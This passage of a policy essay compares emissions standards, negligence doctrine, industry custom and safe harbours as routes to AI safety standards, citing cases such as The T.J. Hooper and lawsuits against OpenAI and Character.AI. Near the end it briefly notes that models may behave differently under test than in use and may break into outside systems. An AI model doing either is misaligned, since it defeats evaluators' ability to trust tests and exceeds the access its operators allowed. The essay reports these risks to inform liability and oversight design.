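In 1960 California passed a law requiring exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two devices. Carmakers said for years that they weren't ready. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent suppliers, and the carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own. The US Justice Department later accused them of having conspired to delay the technology, and they settled in 1969 without admitting it. Because the requirement depended on suppliers' progress, the carmakers could postpone it only until outside suppliers built devices that worked.

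A European case is better established. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, and they had assured one another that they wouldn't use it fully. Daimler wasn't fined because it reported the collusion.

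Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to hold back improvements. When the EPA identifies the best 12% of plants, it leaves out those that only recently reached the lowest achievable emissions, so a breakthrough doesn't immediately tighten the limit. The 1990 law also offered six extra years to plants that cut their emissions by 90% before the EPA proposed a limit. Japanese officials similarly left out hybrid cars when setting the fuel targets for 2015. These measures weaken the standard in the short run to keep companies innovating.

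### Industry custom in court

A person harmed by a company's failure to take reasonable care can sue for negligence. The company may answer that it did what everyone else in its industry does. King and Lenox saw this defense as one attraction of Responsible Care, because a member could cite the codes after an accident to show that it had followed accepted practice.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios. Other tugs heard the weather forecast on theirs and took shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners of the two tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must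 ultimately decide what care requires.

Either side can therefore use custom as evidence, but it does not settle the case. Suppose one AI developer tests its models in trials with real beginners, while four others use only exam questions. If an injured person sues one of the four, that developer can show that most of the industry tests the same way, and the injured person can cite the trials to show that more realistic testing was possible.

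Under a formula Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a $2 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer should adopt it even if none of its rivals has. The formula works only if the court can estimate those probabilities. If it can't, it is likely to rely more on custom.

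Medicine has traditionally been an exception, since courts have mostly judged doctors by what other doctors do. But in 1974, Washington State's highest court ruled that eye specialists should have given a young patient a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

### Negligence claims against AI developers

Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded in a 2024 report for RAND that developers could face considerable liability if they release models without rigorous safety procedures, and that adopting industry-leading practices would reduce that liability. This gives developers a reason to stay close to the best of their peers. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has considered whether AI developers should instead be judged like doctors, by their profession's own standards. Courts would then give far more weight to AI developers' customs,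 which are only a few years old.

A Georgia court came close to relying on industry custom in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. On negligence, it noted testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. That reasoning leaves open whether the whole industry was careful enough. A plaintiff who argues that it wasn't must identify a better precaution, which is harder when the methods are new and the companies hold most of the knowledge.

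In the same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with its chatbots. The judge allowed claims of negligence and defective design, treating the app as a product for some purposes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided how much care would have been enough.

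Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence law is a poor fit for AI. A developer may take every known precaution and still release a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. He proposes strict liability for some harms, which means developers would be liable even when they were careful. Whether they paid damages for those harms would then not depend on what their rivals do. Critics worry that strict liability could discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones.

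### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some claims if it meets a stated standard. Without one, complying with a safety law usually doesn't defeat a negligence claim, because courts treat the law as a minimum. A safe harbour can make the stated standard the most that a company has to do.

In 2018, Ohio created a legal safe harbour for companies that suffer data breaches. A company can defend itself against certain claims if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the framework's publisher revises it, the company has a year to comply with the new version. The protection therefore depends on a standard that an outside body can raise.

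Two proposals from 2025 would have extended the idea to AI. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some injury cases. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from certain lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers published documents describing how their models work and what their limits are.

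The RISE Act and SB 813 would both reward developers for doing more than nothing, but the RISE Act's main condition is disclosure, much of which leading companies already provide. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still find that the whole industry had lagged, but a safe harbour set at existing practice would prevent that finding in the cases it covers. SB 813 could have demanded more, depending on how strict the certifying bodies were and whether developers could choose a lenient one.

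### What carries over to AI

AI has few leading developers, as nuclear power has few operators. A regulator can therefore examine each company closely, but has few companies to average. The top 12% of the twelve developers with published frameworks is between one and two companies. Under the Clean Air Act's rule for small industries, regulators would instead average the best five. Their average SaferAI score is about 26%, above the median of 18% but less than half the peer ceiling of 54%.

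The Clean Air Act and Top Runner rely on measurements that engineers broadly trust. A plant's mercury emissions are closely related to the harm the law is meant to prevent. AI evaluations are much newer, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use, so the 12% of companies that score best on a poor test could all be unsafe.

AI also changes faster than these industries' rules do. The braking rule may take effect fifteen years after the pledge, and the EPA has eight years to review the risk that remains under its limits. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-2, a model that wrote short passages of often incoherent text. The ozone treaty is a more useful precedent because governments tightened it after three years and again after five. They could do so partly because they agreed on which chemicals to eliminate and had substitutes for them. AI developers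 have no such substitute for a dangerous capability that also makes a model useful.

Measurement may be the largest obstacle. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, including plants outside the programme. Road safety researchers can count crashes, but nobody can count the catastrophes that AI safeguards prevented. A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards work when the danger is rare and models keep changing. Researchers could learn more from smaller, more frequent events, such as thefts of model weights or models breaking into outside systems, if all developers had to report them in the same way, whether or not they had signed a pledge.
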